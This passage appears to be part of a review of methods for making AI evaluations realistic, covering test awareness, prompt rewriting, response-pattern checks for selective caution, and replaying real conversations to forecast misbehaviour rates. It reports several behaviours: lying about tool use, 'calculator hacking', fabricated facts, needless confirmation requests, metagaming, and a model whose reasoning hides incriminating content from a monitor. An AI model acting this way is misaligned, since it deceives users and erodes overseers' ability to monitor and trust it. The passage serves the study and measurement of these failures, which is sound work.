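They also tried using a similar amount of computation to run longer tests, with 235 turns instead of 30. Picking the most worrying part of each long test found more concerning behaviour than refinement did, but those parts were less realistic. Long tests may therefore be better when an evaluator is looking for failures, and refined tests may be better when the worry is that the model behaves well only in tests.

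The second method runs the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, while the evaluator model still plays the user and supplies the tool outputs. On 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three models were not statistically significant. The models mentioned being tested about as often as before, so a test can become harder to recognise without the model mentioning tests any less.

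In a stricter version of the UK comparison, researchers took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, simulated the rest, and compared each result with the original session. When either method was used alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 identified the simulation more than 80% of the time. The models in the UK study had done little better than guessing. The two studies used different models, simulations and prompts, so the contrast does not prove that newer models are better at recognising tests. Still, evaluators can't assume that a simulation that fooled older models will also fool newer ones. Replaying real conversations seems to avoid much of the problem, since Williams and colleagues found rates of test awareness close to those in real traffic.

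### Rewriting prompts

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, changed only the prompts. They started with 371 role-play prompts and used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to score how much each prompt resembled real use. A language model rewrote each prompt in seven ways to make it more natural, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring rewrite, or the original if no rewrite scored higher. Six models then answered both the original prompts and the resulting set, and AI judges labelled each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

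When the prompts looked real, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from a statistically insignificant 3 points for gpt-oss-20b to 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave well in tests and badly in use.

But the rewriting also changed the task. In one original prompt, the model played an employee who had missed a deadline and wanted to avoid blame, and the manager asked why it was late. Claude Opus 4.1 made up technical problems, which suited the role. In the rewrite, a user in the same position asked what to tell the manager, and the model recommended honesty. A model could well write a lie for a fictional character and advise a real person against lying, whether or not it suspects a test.

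The probe scores are another reason for doubt. Only 26% of the final prompts passed the probe's threshold for resembling real use, up from 15% of the originals. That is a small change compared with the large fall in deception. Xiong and colleagues found that deception fell more often where the score had risen more, but those may also be the prompts where the task changed most.

Devbunova's experiment shows that a probe trained to distinguish tests from real use can detect the format of a prompt instead of its purpose. She trained the probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,076 benchmark questions as examples of tests and 1,076 chat messages as examples of real use. She then tried it on combinations of format and purpose that were not in the training data. The probe labelled as tests 94.5% of chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions and none of the conversational test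 items.

Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten chat messages and correctly classified every conversational test item. Those items all came from one data set, so the new probe may partly have learned to recognise that data set. The experiment used only one small model. The role-play study used a different probe, trained on a larger model, which may or may not have the same fault.

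### Varying realism on purpose

An evaluator can vary realism deliberately, as in a factorial design. Each task needs at least two versions with the same request and stakes that differ in a single cue. The cue might be a file full of placeholder names, simulated tool outputs instead of real ones, or a statement that the model is being tested. In the role-play study, a fair comparison would have needed either two role-plays or two requests for advice.

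Comparing the two versions task by task gives a more precise result than testing each version on separate tasks. Suppose the system misbehaves only in the realistic version on a share u of n tasks, and only in the artificial version on a share v. The difference between the two rates is u − v, and its standard error is

√((u + v − (u − v)²) / n)

Suppose each of 200 tasks has a realistic and an artificial version, and the system misbehaves in both versions on 20% of tasks, only in the realistic version on 12%, and only in the artificial version on 4%. The misbehaviour rates are then 32% for the realistic versions and 24% for the artificial ones, and the difference of eight points has a standard error of 2.8 points. With two separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and each set would need 2.6 times as many tasks to match the precision of the paired design.

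The evaluator can use the difference to correct a larger, cheaper test. If the evaluator also runs the artificial version on another 800 similar tasks, they can add the eight points to its rate over all 1,000 tasks. This is the augmented estimate again, with the artificial test in place of a prediction model. Its standard error is about 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 points from the 200 realistic runs alone.

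The correction only estimates how the model behaves in the most realistic version of the test, which may still differ from real use. If the rate is the same in the realistic and less realistic versions, the evaluator should also check whether the model is worse at recognising the realistic one as a test. A model that recognises both equally well may behave the same in both but differently with real users.

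### Why high-stakes situations look like tests

Some situations are so rare in real use that a model may suspect a test when it encounters one, however realistic the test is. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations, of which 10,000 are tests. If a tenth of the tests and one in a million real conversations give it a chance to sabotage safety research, then about 1,100 conversations offer that chance, and 1,000 of them are tests. A model that knew these figures and found itself in such a conversation should conclude that there was a 91% chance it was being tested.

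This suspicion does not necessarily bias the result. A model whose suspicion depends only on the task would be just as suspicious in the 100 real cases, so the two shares in the bias formula would be equal. Souly and colleagues similarly argue that if tests and real use contained the same tasks, suspicion caused by the task would arise equally often in both.

The bias returns if real cases contain evidence missing from the tests, such as months of project history or colleagues whose messages fit together, because the model would then be less likely to suspect a test in the real cases. The figures can also change over time. If AI companies start to give models this kind of research routinely, such requests will no longer be a sign of a test, and a model may treat them differently than it did in earlier tests.

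### Checking the pattern of responses

An evaluator can also look for signs of unusual behaviour within one model's test results. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a pattern of passes and fails is, given the model's estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one called l_z. It starts from the log-probability of the whole pattern,

L = Σ (y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P))

and then

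l_z = (L − expected L) / standard deviation of L

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of ten hard ones. Its l_z is 0 if it passes nine easy items and one hard one, but about −3 if it passes seven easy items and three hard ones, even though the total is ten passes in both cases.

The researchers tried this on HarmBench, where a pass usually means refusing a harmful request. They told models they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible on every item, only in the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the cutoff for l_z at −0.87 so that it would flag 10% of the 171 ordinary models.

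| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 28 of 31 runs |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 runs |
| On every item | 11 of 31 runs |

The check flagged at least 80% of the runs for each of the three wordings of the selective instructions. But each wording had only ten or eleven runs, and eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. False alarms could also outnumber real cases. If ten models in 1,000 behaved selectively and the check flagged nine of them, it would also flag 99 of the 990 ordinary models.

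Caution on every item is harder to catch because it looks like the normal behaviour of a stricter model. To detect it, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the model's ability, estimated from a 40-item test, with an earlier estimate for the same model. This caught 84% of these runs. Using both checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run, though a second check adds false alarms. The comparison fails if the evaluator has no earlier estimate, or if the model was already behaving this way when the evaluator made that estimate.

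All the models in this experiment were following instructions. A model that had learned to hide its behaviour might vary its answers in ways that are harder to detect, and the experiment does not show that the checks would catch it. The instructions also made the models look safer than they were, whereas hiding a dangerous skill would mean deliberately scoring lower. The study did not test that case.

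The same study compared hosted models' answers with their earlier answers to the same questions. One model gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months, whereas ordinary variation between runs would have changed about 2%. Even a perfectly realistic test of that model would have measured a system that people were no longer using.

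## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A developer that already has millions of users doesn't have to invent a realistic test, because it can reuse conversations that people have had with an earlier model. OpenAI has tried this on its GPT-5 models, under the name deployment simulation, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

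1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the evaluator's list.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count how often a grader model flags the replies. This rate is the forecast.
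5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

A uniform sample has about the same mix of requests as real use, so the evaluator doesn't have to reweight the results or guess which requests will cause failures.

Nearly all the replies are harmless, which makes rare failures hard to measure. If a behaviour occurs in five of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 200,000 contains about ten cases, and the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 32%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its experiments could measure. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would be missing from about 90% of samples of a million, so measuring it calls for rare-event methods or deliberately difficult prompts.

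### Forecasts for four models

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 categories and compared them with real conversations from the second and third weeks after release. Eleven of these categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

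The researchers forecast whether a behaviour would become more common by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model. They made the same forecast using challenging prompts, which are real requests that earlier models had handled badly. Those prompts exist only for nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 comparisons.

| Actual change in rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
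|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the 13 comparisons with larger changes. The two methods disagreed in five of them, and the simulation was right each time. If each method were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. Three of the five disagreements concern extremism, where none of the challenging prompts had produced a failure in any of the models. As with a saturated benchmark, those prompts could not show a change in either direction.

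The simulation also got the direction right for 84% of changes of at least 1.5 times in the wider set of categories, including those with no challenging prompts.

### No overall gain over last time's rates

With much less work, a developer could predict that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was better than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

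The score for a forecast p, when the observed rate is r, was

−(r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p))

where lower is better. This is a proper scoring rule, but errors on common behaviours affect the average much more than errors of the same proportion on rare ones. The table shows four categories that had a large effect, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
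|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on lying about tools (first row). The rate tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. But the loss on fabricated facts slightly outweighs that gain, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

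Across 60 forecasts for three models, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's old rates, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

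The simulation looks better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat the old rates in eight of them, but in only three of the other nine categories. This split favours the simulation in the first group and the old rates in the second, because using the old rates means forecasting no change, which must be wrong where rates changed a lot and nearly right where they changed little. A developer also does not know before release which group a category belongs to.

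A developer can see which forecasts differ from the previous model's observed rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the actual rate moved in the forecast direction in five of those cases. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but on its own it is weak evidence that the rate will move that way.

The forecasts also went through several versions. Each p-value below is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if neither method were better.

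| Version | Beat old rates | p | Beat challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues improved the simulation in April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use, but they say nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes. One was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, and the other had made the forecasts from challenging prompts worse than they should have been. Both made the simulation look better than it should have. The researchers say the result of the final comparison with challenging prompts should not count as confirmation, even though p is below 0.05.

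### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It implies about 12 cases in 700,000 replies, compared with about 246 at the observed rate, so chance cannot explain the difference.

To find the cause, the researchers ran another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. This splits the error into two parts:

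forecast / observed = (forecast / own replay) × (own replay / observed)

The first ratio is the history error, because both replays use the same model and software and only the conversations differ. The second ratio is the environment error, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same, but one set of replies comes from the simulation and the other from the real product.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment's imperfections must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error.

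It makes sense that the environment contributed most to the largest errors. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 in the same product within a few months, so people were probably asking for much the same things. But a model can misuse a browser tool in the simulation only if the tool is offered in the same way as in the product, and a small difference there could affect every relevant conversation. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their sampling software differed from the product's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

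A larger sample would not have helped, because environment error is a bias. The two errors can also cancel. If the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by coincidence, and the method may fail for the next model.

A developer can measure the environment error before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations, because that model's real rates are already known. The developer can also compare the two models' simulated rates, so that an error affecting both equally cancels out. The simulated rates of harassment were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the real 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 is. Across the nine comparable kinds of disallowed content, however,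 this correction would have reduced the average error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that release, now uses this method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, simulating both on GPT-5.5's conversations. The median environment error had fallen to a factor of 1.2. Two changes were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for the number of categories, so one of the two changes could easily be noise.

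History error might be easier to reduce. Rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, so sampling only the most recent conversations might help. But OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so the variation did not come only from users.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has listed

A replay can also reveal a new kind of misbehaviour, which a test written for known problems may miss. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. In a retrospective check, an automated search of that model's simulated replies found it, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release by running a replay. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

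For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 replies would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten is 0.5%. If there were up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing at least one because it appeared fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The search of real conversations found no new kinds.

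This guarantee relies on the strong assumption that the search notices every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of a similar monitor, which scores misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. The researchers took serious cases, with a score of 3, and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of them at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases scored 3 or 4, so they might miss many examples of a new problem.

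### Whether the model recognises a replay

Replayed conversations contain few of the cues that let a model recognize a test. The table shows three measures of evaluation awareness for GPT-5.2. Metagaming is a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

| Source of replies | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
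| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

The replay is far closer to real use than any of the tests, but it isn't identical. The rates in the third column correspond to about 54 mentions in real use and 21 in the replay, with roughly 300,000 replies in each. A comment in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors and unexpected file changes prompt some of the mentions in real use, and that the replay lacked some of these errors and changes.

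This was also an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies. A model that could recognise its own style might detect that it did not write those replies, and the experiment did not test this.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Chat replies are easier to replay than agent sessions. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, servers and websites, and the evaluator usually can't restore all of these to their earlier state. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems instead could cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast.

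OpenAI's researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, its coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated tool call can get the same response, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
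- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services.

A GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the same as guessing. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned its instructions over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different or stronger judge might still notice flaws.

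Comparing the replay's rates with known rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. For GPT-5.5, the simulation forecast slightly more misbehaviour in several categories, nearly all of it minor. Severity 3 cases made up 0.01% for both models, and none reached severity 4.

OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

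The same document reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitor reads. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, it would flag Astra half as often even if the two models behaved equally well. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so, and it also behaved better than Sol in other tests. But an evaluator would need to know that the monitor catches about the same share of misbehaviour for both models before relying on the comparison.

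### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, only a little better than chance.

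Forecasts with an average error of 2.44 are still useful to people outside OpenAI. The company does not routinely publish its old rates, so outsiders can't simply assume that those rates will persist. Some of the errors are much larger than the average, however. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two more models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

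The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the others. WildChat has few conversations suited to testing for these. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Replaying WildChat did, however, reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly the real rate, though none of the people in WildChat had used that model.

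Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in forecast rates of misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depends on the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how sure the model was.

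They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models with published Petri results, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Such close agreement is surprising, because WildChat prompts come from ordinary chats and Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may partly reflect common faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse, rather than the rare dangers it is meant to detect.

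The paper acknowledges that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. An older OpenAI model gave almost the same ranking when used as the judge, but it could share that preference. The real rates in the study all came from OpenAI's products, so nobody yet knows how well WildChat forecasts the behaviour of other companies' models.

### Errors that the check after release cannot reveal

Because the researchers grade the forecast and the outcome the same way, the two can match perfectly even if the grader misses half of all cases. They had validated their graders earlier, but the match is not further evidence that the graders are right.

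Excluded conversations cause a similar problem. The study left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If half of all use falls outside the sample and misbehaviour is three times as common there, the overall rate is twice the measured one. The check after release would not show this difference, because it leaves out the same conversations.

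Each replay also covers only one reply. In real use, a model's answer affects what the user says next, and some harms may build up slowly. The observed rate of encouraging emotional reliance was 32.1 per 100,000, about three times the forecast of 10.6, though at least part of that gap probably came from the environment. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. It also requires a simulated user, which makes the conversation less realistic.

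The check shows how accurate the forecasts remain when use changes in ordinary ways, but the four models were similar versions of one product. If a model can do something new, users may make requests that appear in no earlier conversation. Old conversations would then be a poor sample, no matter how many the developer replayed.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the main result, and doing so would take another developer's private records. OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the grading prompts, ran the simulations and measured the outcomes. Registering the forecasts in advance limits how much it could adjust them, and the researchers published the result that went against their method. (Outside readers can easily miss it. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% figure but not the failure to beat the old rates.)

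The system works only if the developer checks its forecasts against the real failure rates. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, then changed its simulation so much that it could not make a fair comparison. It says it will prioritize these comparisons in future. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping a working copy of the old software and grader until it has checked the forecast.
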